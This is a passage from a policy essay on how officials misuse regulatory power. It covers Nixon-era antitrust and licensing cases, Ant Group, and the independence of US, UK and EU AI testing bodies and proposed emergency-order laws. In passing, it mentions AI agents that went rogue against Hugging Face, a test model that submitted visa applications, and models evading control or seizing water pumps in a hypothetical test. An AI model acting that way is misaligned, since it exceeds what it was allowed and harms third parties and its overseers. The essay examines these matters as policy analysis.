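The FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, had once led the Republican National Committee, but the commission renewed both licences. The company still had to pay lawyers to answer the challenges, and D'Alemberte says that its share price fell from $38 to $16 or $17 in the following months. American shares in general were also falling, so the challenges may not explain the whole drop. Katharine Graham, who ran the company, responded by spending more on the stations' news, but an owner with less money or less nerve might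 have told reporters to be careful.

Nixon's motive is clearer in his dealings with the three television networks. The Justice Department was preparing an antitrust suit over their control of evening programmes. In July 1971 Nixon told his aide Charles Colson that they should keep the threat of the suit if it would do more than the suit itself to improve the networks' programming. This is almost pure rent extraction, with favourable coverage in place of money. The department sued in April 1972. A log at the Miller Center records a conversation about the suit that touched on Colson, programming and a report to the president. The *Post* reported Nixon's instruction in 1997.

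### ITT and the Republican convention

Nixon also intervened to help a company. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) was a conglomerate that owned hotels, bakeries and a car rental business. In 1969 Richard McLaren, the head of the antitrust division, sued to undo three of its acquisitions, the largest of which was the insurer Hartford Fire. ITT won the trial over its acquisition of Grinnell, a sprinkler maker, and the government had until 20 April 1971 to appeal.

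On 19 April Nixon telephoned the deputy attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, and ordered him to drop the appeal. He said he would dismiss McLaren if the order wasn't understood. Instead, the department got more time from the Supreme Court. Two days later Attorney General John Mitchell warned Nixon that interfering would cause political trouble, and Nixon gave way. The government filed its appeal in May.

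At the end of July the department settled all three cases. ITT kept Hartford, sold several other businesses, including its car rental company, and accepted limits on future acquisitions. By then its hotel subsidiary, Sheraton, had pledged money to help San Diego host the 1972 Republican convention, as much as $400,000 by some accounts.

The pledge and the settlement became a scandal in February 1972, when the columnist Jack Anderson published a memo that appeared to connect them and attributed it to Dita Beard, an ITT lobbyist. Beard called it a forgery, and nobody has settled whether it was. At Senate hearings that spring, Kleindienst swore that the White House had not pressed him over the cases. A tape log at the Miller Center has headings for White House strategy on the case, San Diego and a "contribution", so the president and his staff were at least discussing how to respond.

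In October 1973, Kleindienst acknowledged that Nixon had called him two and a half years earlier. He pleaded guilty in May 1974 to failing to testify fully, and the House Judiciary Committee released a transcript of the call that summer.

The order to drop the appeal is as well documented as any in this history. On the tape, Nixon objects to McLaren's campaign against companies merely for being large. The scandal arose from a different suspected motive, ITT's pledge, but ITT made the pledge in May, so it can't have caused an order in April. It could still have influenced the settlement in July, though McLaren said it had not. He said an outside financial analyst had warned that selling Hartford would badly weaken ITT, and he could point to the businesses ITT had to give up. Prosecutors never charged anyone with trading the settlement for the pledge.

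Nixon gave his order privately, by telephone, and it concerned one company's case on the day before a deadline. If he had instead announced a rule for all conglomerates, a defender could fairly argue that voters elect presidents partly to set antitrust policy, and that he was entitled to stop suing conglomerates for their size if he thought it was bad economics. Congress responded to the affair in 1974 with the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest and makes companies disclose most of their lobbying over it.

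### Ant Group and China's technology companies

China has no independent prosecutors or congressional hearings to bring out such evidence, and their absence matters in the dispute over Ant Group. Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment service Alipay and arranges loans for its users. It planned to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 for about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale ever. Its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai on 24 October that compared Chinese banks to pawnshops and criticised financial regulators as outdated. Four agencies summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day.

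Regulators had a real financial risk to worry about. By June 2020 Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of outstanding loans. Banks and other investors had funded about 98% of them, so Ant earned fees for choosing borrowers while they bore most of the losses if borrowers failed to repay. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of each loan they made jointly with a bank. Applied to all of Ant's loans, that would have raised the amount Ant funded itself from about 43 billion yuan to 645 billion. Investors who bought shares on 5 November without knowing this would have badly overpaid.

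The timing still looks suspicious. The securities regulator had approved the Shanghai sale on 21 October, three days before Ma's speech, and nothing about Ant's loans changed in the next two weeks. One innocent explanation is that the agencies had failed to coordinate. The securities regulator checks what a company discloses to investors, while banking regulators focus on credit. They must have started drafting their rules before the speech. If so, the speech may only have made an existing dispute urgent.

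The *Wall Street Journal* reported within days, citing Chinese officials, that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale and that the speech had angered him. It later reported that the government was also concerned about investors behind Ant with ties to political families outside Xi's circle. If both reports are right, Xi had financial, personal and factional reasons to stop the sale, and any one of them might have been enough.

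The actions that followed suggest that the government was pursuing a wider policy as well as punishing Ma. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. It fined the delivery company Meituan for similar conduct, and the internet regulator punished the taxi service Didi over its handling of data. The government also banned most profit-making school tutoring, though that industry's leaders had made no speeches like Ma's. A grudge against Ma can't explain the action against other companies, but it could explain why regulators acted against his first, and why he almost disappeared from public view for about three months after his speech. He gave up control of Ant in 2023, and that July regulators fined it about 7 billion yuan. In February 2025 he was among the business leaders Xi invited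 to a televised meeting, which investors took as a sign that the campaign was over.

The risk and the dates are well documented, but no internal order or recording has become public in the six years since the suspension. The claim that Xi was punishing Ma therefore rests on inference and the accounts of unnamed officials.

### How proof of motive came out

| Case | Power that officials used | Best evidence of motive | Time before the public had it |
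|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Settling an antitrust suit | A company memorandum | Nearly 5 years |
| KTBC | Granting and improving licences | Interviews and archives, with no direct proof | 21 years for the first major press investigation, 47 for Caro's book |
| The *Post*'s stations | Renewing licences | A White House tape | 20 months |
| Television networks | Threatening an antitrust suit | A White House tape | 26 years |
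| ITT | Dropping an appeal | Kleindienst's admission, then a tape | 2½ years |
| Ant Group | Approving a share sale | Unnamed officials in the press | Days, but still unconfirmed |

In every case, officials used existing powers that let them decide either way. The antitrust cases had legal arguments on both sides and the licences were due for renewal anyway, so officials did not need to invent a charge. This is a large part of why motive was so hard to prove. When the law allows either outcome, favouritism need not involve a visible breach of the law, so the only evidence of it may be what officials told each other in private.

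The American record is also skewed towards Nixon. Three of the six cases became clear because he recorded conversations in his offices and on his telephones from 1971 to 1973, and an impeachment inquiry and later releases made the recordings public. Without the tapes, the *Post* case would look much like the KTBC case, with some suggestive facts and firm denials. Other presidents may have behaved better or may only have left fewer recordings, so these cases can't show how common such conduct is.

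The wait for evidence also depends on whether the company wants it made public. The *Post* had good reason to investigate who was behind the challenges, whereas AT&T and ITT had no reason to publicise how they reached their settlements. A company that sues can now get evidence much faster. The Pentagon's memorandum was in a court record within weeks of Anthropic's exclusion in March 2026.

When nobody sues, the public may have to wait for the archives to open. If officials follow the Presidential Records Act of 1978, people can begin requesting a president's papers five years after he leaves office, and he can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years. For a term that ends in January 2029, requests could begin in 2034 at the earliest, and much of what would reveal motive could stay closed until 2041.

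## The independence of the bodies that test and audit AI

A test can show the public how dangerous a model is much sooner than lawsuits and archives usually reveal officials' motives, as long as the tester has no stake in which side the result helps. In June 2026, for example, a public test by a trusted outsider might have shown within days whether Fable 5's safeguards were weaker than other models'. The US government has a centre that could have run such a test, but in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, and by November its officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

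### Five parts of independence

A testing body is independent if people with a stake in its findings can't change them or keep them quiet. That depends on who controls five things:

- the appointment of its head
- the head's removal, and the permitted reasons for it
- its budget
- what it publishes
- individual cases, such as which model it tests and what it concludes.

Economists have scored the independence of central banks on similar lists for decades. They look at practice as well as law, for instance by counting how often the governor changes. If governors with eight-year terms keep leaving after one year, they are less secure than the statute suggests.

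Publication protects the public best when the body has to publish everything. Suppose a centre announces that it will test 100 models, and 20 turn out to have serious flaws. If it normally publishes every result and an official suppresses the 20 bad ones, anyone can work out from the gaps which models are flawed. If it normally publishes only half of its results, chosen for reasons unrelated to what the tests found, the official has to suppress only ten bad reports, and 60 results are missing. Only a third of those 60 models have serious flaws, so customers can learn very little from a missing report.

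A tester also needs independence from developers. A body that the president can't interfere with may still rely on companies for access to their models, for explanations of how the models work and for its staff's next jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration's trouble with Boeing was mostly this kind of dependence on the company it regulated.

### CAISI in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden's administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It has never had the power to demand a model from a developer or stop a release, so it tests models by agreement.

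In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he lost the job within days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department said it decided to go in another direction and selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a different account from the *Washington Post*, whose unnamed sources said that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic.

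Burns's past work at Anthropic was a reasonable cause for caution, since he would have been responsible for testing its models. But the usual remedy is for an official to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the old employer. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, which was then suing the government. If the *Post*'s sources are right, this looks more like political disfavour than concern about a conflict of interest. In its version of events, the department doesn't explain what it learned about Burns after choosing him.

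Fall held the post for three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it but gave no details. According to CyberScoop, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI on top of his existing job. Three heads in about three months is a very bad sign by the central bankers' measure, whatever the reason for each departure.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. OpenAI expected to spend $10 million on compute every hour and three quarters in 2026. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is mildly reassuring, although a company might also prefer a better-funded tester without legal powers to a regulator that has them.

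CAISI also stopped publishing. In 2025 it had released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He pointed out that the reports came soon after the president's June order on AI security, which assigned other agencies to build hacking tests (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

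Some secrecy is reasonable here, as it is for the government's hacking tests, and developers may share more if they trust the centre to keep secrets. But a centre can publish its conclusion without the dangerous details. CAISI has published nothing about Fable 5, so its favourable opinion of the model's safeguards is publicly known only from Anthropic's description, and Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake. The White House's framework for reviewing models is also secret, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules for frontier AI.

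The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn, after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence* and was last changed on 30 September. Renaming a testing centre does no harm, but NIST's standards depend on precise terms, and most researchers use "superintelligence" for something that doesn't exist yet.

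### Moving the testers closer to the president

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report and adds that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

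A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. This argument is serious because a small office several steps away from the president can be completely independent and have no effect. If the centre's testers had been involved in June, Lutnick's letter might have described the flaw in Fable 5. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Leaving Commerce might also reduce one conflict of interest, because that department promotes American exports, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors.

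The British institute is the best evidence for this argument. It began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister, and it quickly obtained money, staff and access to models. But it also kept publishing. Critics of the American move worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, and outsiders have no published findings to check against. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that staff don't feel free to disagree with the White House.

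### The accord and its auditors

The administration has asked the companies to do much of the checking themselves. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
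2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December members of his AI task force met the signatories and agreed deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

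The auditors will therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, each will have to judge its client's controls largely by the client's standards or by its own opinion.

An outside auditor's independence is also limited, because the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's report. American financial auditors had the same conflict of interest before 2002. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors, restricted what else auditors could sell their clients, and created a board to inspect audit firms. The accord has something like the committee of independent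 directors, but no body that inspects auditors.

Limited access would make AI audits particularly unreliable. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching, filling in forms and running code. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way. An auditor needs to see all the steps to catch that mistake, and the developer decides whether to share them.

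The best defence of the accord is that six companies agreed in an afternoon to checks that Congress might have debated for years. The accord may also have more force than its text suggests. The FTC can sue a company that breaks a public promise to its customers. In new guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes, the Department of Justice (2026) quotes an official who wants companies that use AI to "welcome independent testing". A developer that dismissed its auditor might therefore get harsher treatment in a later criminal case. If so, officials would decide how much a broken promise matters, and the accord contains no rule to limit their discretion.

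### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Its influence comes from the considerable powers its members hold in their other jobs.

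The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how company audits work and fail.

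Michael is to build the system through which developers report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents to the government. The country probably needs one, since OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The choice of Michael is harder to defend, because an official with no history with Anthropic could have collected the same reports. He wrote the memorandum behind the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, which is now supposed to report its most serious incidents through a system he designs while its lawsuit against his department continues. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

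Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter that requires discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The government can answer that the year's worst incidents were cyberattacks, which intelligence agencies understand better than consumer regulators do. That is a better reason to consult Clayton than to put him in charge, because his agencies routinely classify information and an independent tester has to publish its findings.

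### Notice before a case opens or settles

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche, who defended Trump in his criminal cases before joining the government, created it in a memorandum of 13 October. Two of his deputies, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, co-chair it.

If the Justice Department's task force on AI misuse asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an investigation involving AI and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, and the process isn't supposed to slow cases down, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The National Law Review notes that the memorandum uses the word "should" and doesn't appear to require the task force's approval, but it still expects some delay. It adds that companies' lawyers will have another place to make their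 case besides the local prosecutor's office.

Central coordination can prevent conflicts among the 93 US attorneys, two of whom could otherwise investigate the same developer under conflicting theories. The danger is that political appointees will hear about every important case while they can still stop it. In 1971, President Nixon had to find out about the ITT appeal and telephone the deputy attorney general to interfere with it. Under the new arrangement, the officials who receive the notices are also the department's main contact with the Force, which reports to the president. No evidence has emerged that anybody has used this route to help or hurt a company, though the only sign might be that prosecutors did not bring a case.

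The task force also absorbed an older unit set up to challenge state AI laws in court, along with its staff and open cases. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memorandum that created the unit in January, criticises having 50 different state regimes and calls for AI companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The same Justice Department body therefore coordinates cases against AI companies and tries to free them from state regulators, who might act when federal officials don't.

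### Donations, jobs and investments

Critics in both parties think money explains the administration's approach. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*, says technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort and to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Most of that presumably came from Elon Musk, since campaign filings show he spent more than $250 million on the election.

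| Donor | Connection to AI | Gifts to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | He is OpenAI's president | $25 million in 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | The firm has invested in OpenAI | $12 million since the inauguration |
| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which owns a frontier developer | At least $5 million in 2025 |
| Asha Jadeja | Google investor | At least $5 million in 2025 |
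| Stephen Schwarzman | His firm, Blackstone, invests in data centres | At least $5 million in 2025 |

The Brockmans' gift alone was two and a half times CAISI's annual budget. Federal law bars government contractors from making such donations, but their executives can give their own money.

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the relationship between AI companies and officials "too cozy". Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said Trump had been absent on AI because he thinks the companies' billionaire owners are on his side. Both men have political reasons to say so, and donors may like Trump because he already agreed with them about regulation.

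The donations could also be a sign of capture or rent extraction, depending on whether the donors wanted weak rules or feared what officials might do to them. OpenAI's treatment in June is ambiguous too. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, while Anthropic, which according to its chief executive had not supported Trump, got an order with 90 minutes' notice. This matches the tariff study, where officials favoured Republican donors. But OpenAI still had to restrict its best model, so $25 million from its president didn't buy it an exemption.

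People also move between the industry and the government. Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Kupor and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until this year, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the centre that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. A ban on such moves would deprive the government of expertise, but each move gives officials a reason to think about their next employer.

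Investments create a more direct conflict. Federal law normally keeps officials out of decisions that affect their own finances. David Sacks, the White House AI czar until this year, received ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping some of his technology investments. He argued that rules would slow American companies in their race with China. He may well believe that, and many people without investments agree, but when an official has a waiver, the public has to trust that he is acting in good faith.

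### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is more like CAISI than its reputation suggests. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no basis in statute, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Ministers promised in 2024 to make it a separate statutory body but haven't done so. Like CAISI, it relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose investment it wants.

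The institute's independence comes mainly from current practice. Civil service law requires it to recruit on merit, ministers have let it publish regularly, and its budget of roughly $80 million pays for researchers who might otherwise work for developers. A less tolerant government could reverse most of this within weeks.

The European Union's AI Office differs more, because it enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A developer can respond before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the whole decision. A panel of independent experts can also warn the office about dangerous models.

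| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Weak: the administration's choice | Fair: civil service rules | Fair: the Commission's choice, mostly of permanent officials |
| Removal | Weak: one director out within days | Fair: staff have job protection, but ministers can close the institute | Fair: staff have job protection, but the Commission can move them |
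| Budget | Weak: $10 million | Good in size, but at ministers' discretion | Fair: part of the Commission's budget |
| Publication | Weak: stopped in 2026 | Good in practice, with no legal duty | Fair: must list the riskiest models, but keeps much company information secret |
| Individual cases | Weak: White House officials co-manage it | Fair: advice only, within ministers' priorities | Fair: politicians decide, but courts can review |

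The EU's treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, but the Commission is still a political body. It wants a European AI industry, and most of the developers it supervises are American. In September 2025, President Trump threatened trade measures after the Commission fined Google in an antitrust case. A Commission official who is safe from dismissal may still hesitate to fine OpenAI if the US might respond with a tariff on European cars.

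### Removing agency heads after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress protected some American regulators by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she received was that her service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's priorities".

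On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

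A democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can punish a president for what his officials do but can't vote out a commissioner. The argument is weaker for a body that measures things, because an election doesn't help anyone judge whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

CAISSI's director never had this protection, so the ruling changes little for the centre. It matters more for any new body Congress might create. A commission that licensed frontier models would make rules for companies and take them to court, which the Court treats as executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A body that only tested models with developers' consent and published the results would do neither, and Congress might have a better chance of protecting its leaders. The law is unsettled because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power but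 also said it overruled anything left of *Humphrey's*. The Court also left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints.

The ruling already affects AI developers through the FTC. In September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the Force. The president can now dismiss him or any other commissioner if the president dislikes how they handle the inquiry.

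The Congressional Research Service describes some ways Congress can still make an agency less dependent on the president. Congress can require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, set procedures the agency must follow, or require a quorum before a commission can act. It could also require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the other party would have to agree. However, these rules make it harder for an agency to act at all, which might suit a president who wanted developers left alone. Congress could also take powers back from an agency, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that this would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

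## Safeguards against the misuse of oversight

A president who can dismiss the people running an agency can dismiss them for refusing an improper order. If Congress wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models but not punish critics, it has to limit what those officials can do, or give some of their work to people the president can't dismiss. Developers can also write limits into their contracts and train their models to follow them.

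### Limits on emergency orders

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that Congress should legislate as soon as possible, because the government had to improvise its June export order against Anthropic using legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI, and the company got no due process. LawAI takes no position on whether the order was wise.

The most detailed replacement is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model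 helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A published criterion makes it harder for officials to invent a standard for a company they dislike. The minor flaws that Anthropic says the jailbreak revealed in June would probably not have met this criterion. However, officials may be unable to act on a danger that falls just short of the threshold or takes a form nobody thought to list.

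The bill also requires written reasons, which would make it harder for officials to tell a company one thing and reporters another, as they did in June. But officials can write their reasons after the decision, as Emil Michael did when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. A technical assessment must accompany the finding only if the Secretary has published methods for measuring the danger, and the assessment must use those methods. A provisional order can come before both the assessment and the finding.

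Expiry dates stop officials from keeping an order in force as leverage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Some dangers will outlast 90 days, so the bill needs renewals, but they can become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

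The bill is weakest on court review. A court could block a provisional order only on a claim that the power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional, until the Secretary issued a final order. A developer that accepts the power but says the Secretary used it to punish the developer's speech would arguably have to wait for that final order. It could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order, but the Secretary would also decide the outcome. If the provisional order lapsed without a final one, a judge might never examine it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any emergency power to be "subject to prompt judicial review".

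Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would benefit from this rule. The main objection is that a model can do harm before a judge rules. But judges approve search warrants within hours, and under surveillance law the attorney general can start an emergency wiretap immediately and then has seven days to get a judge's approval. Congress could create similar emergency procedures for AI models.

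A judge who hears only the government's account of secret evidence is a poor check. Congress could let a lawyer with a security clearance examine the evidence for the developer, as lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have done. But such a lawyer usually can't discuss the evidence with the client. In a dispute about a model, the developer's engineers are the most likely to spot a mistake, so a few of them would need clearances too. The executive also decides who gets a clearance. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he objected to, and judges ruled four of the orders unconstitutional.

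Under the FRONTIER Act, four congressional committees would receive each order within three days, with any secrets in a classified annex. This would make an order like the June letter much harder to hide. However, a committee run by the president's party may not act on what it learns.

The bill's most ambitious clause makes this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. An official might still avoid the clause by giving a different ground. Lutnick's June letter cited foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary could argue that the clause didn't cover a similar export letter. The clause would also do little about a request that a company chooses to comply with, since nobody would sue.

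### An invented 14-day order

Suppose Congress passed a stricter law that allowed one 14-day order for each danger, and an evaluator then reported that a new model, when asked to, took control of a common type of water pump in 31 of 100 attempts. Of two comparable models, one never succeeded and the other succeeded four times.

| Day | Step | Who signs or decides | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
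| 1 | Commerce orders the developer to switch off the model's ability to operate other computers, but leaves the rest of it running | The head of the testing centre signs the results, and the Commerce Secretary signs the order | The developer gets the reasons and a list of repairs that would end the order |
| 2 | The developer's side examines the evidence | A judge admits a cleared lawyer and two cleared engineers | All the evidence, including the other models' results |
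| 3 | Congress and the public get notice | The Secretary | Committees get the order, the results and a log of White House contacts about the developer. The public learns that the order exists and what danger it concerns |
| 5 | A second evaluator, drawn by lot, repeats the test | The evaluator | Both sides and the judge get the results |
| 8 | The judge holds a hearing, where the government must prove the danger | The judge | The public part of the argument |
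| 10 | The judge upholds, narrows or cancels the order | The judge | The ruling, without the method of attack |
| 14 | The order lapses at midnight | Nobody | Nothing further |

On day 15 the developer can restore the model without permission, and the government can't penalise it for doing so. Commerce can't issue a second order on the same facts. If the danger remains, only the judge can extend the order, for up to 30 days and on new evidence. The judge can also rule on an order that has lapsed. Otherwise, officials could restrict a model for two weeks around its launch and then argue that the lawsuit is moot. American courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and that end too quickly to be litigated.

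An official with a grudge would need the head of the testing centre to sign a false result and a randomly chosen evaluator to reproduce it within days. The comparison with other models would also show whether a company friendlier to the government had the same flaw. The head's signature is the weak point, because the president can replace the head. For an honest official, 14 days may be too short. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department took 18 days to get from the order to its withdrawal, so the judge's power to extend the period would probably matter quite often.

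### Separate agencies and several evaluators

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The FRONTIER Act would repeat part of that arrangement by making the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, responsible for the rules, the licensing of auditors and emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who carries out most of these duties. A separate agency would have less reason to be lenient with exporters, but it would have to compete for the same few experts, and the president could probably dismiss its leaders too.

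Some designs for a new supervisor would create new chances for favouritism. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes requiring every AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, under a charter that needs reapproval every ten years (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). This would take the decision away from the president, but a company that needs a majority in Congress to stay in business would have a strong incentive to please its members.

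Using several evaluators makes it harder for one official to suppress or fabricate a result, but the risk of missing a flaw also depends on who chooses the evaluator. Suppose each of five evaluators would independently miss a certain flaw with probability 20%. If the government picks one at random, the chance of a miss is 20%. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, the flaw goes undetected whenever at least one of them would miss it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

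According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Only the very largest would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe. This power gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but officials could also use it to pressure them.

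Auditors also need standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's federal blueprint relies on third-party audits and risk evaluations whose methods don't exist yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that there is no independent private market for such audits, so the government would have to do them at first. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have funded some of this work by giving CAISI $100 million a year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's budget at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press's figure.

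### State audits and the attempt to override them

State laws are valuable as a safeguard against federal misuse mainly because an auditor working under Illinois law, for example, doesn't report to the president. An administration that suppressed its own tests of a friendly developer couldn't easily suppress a state's.

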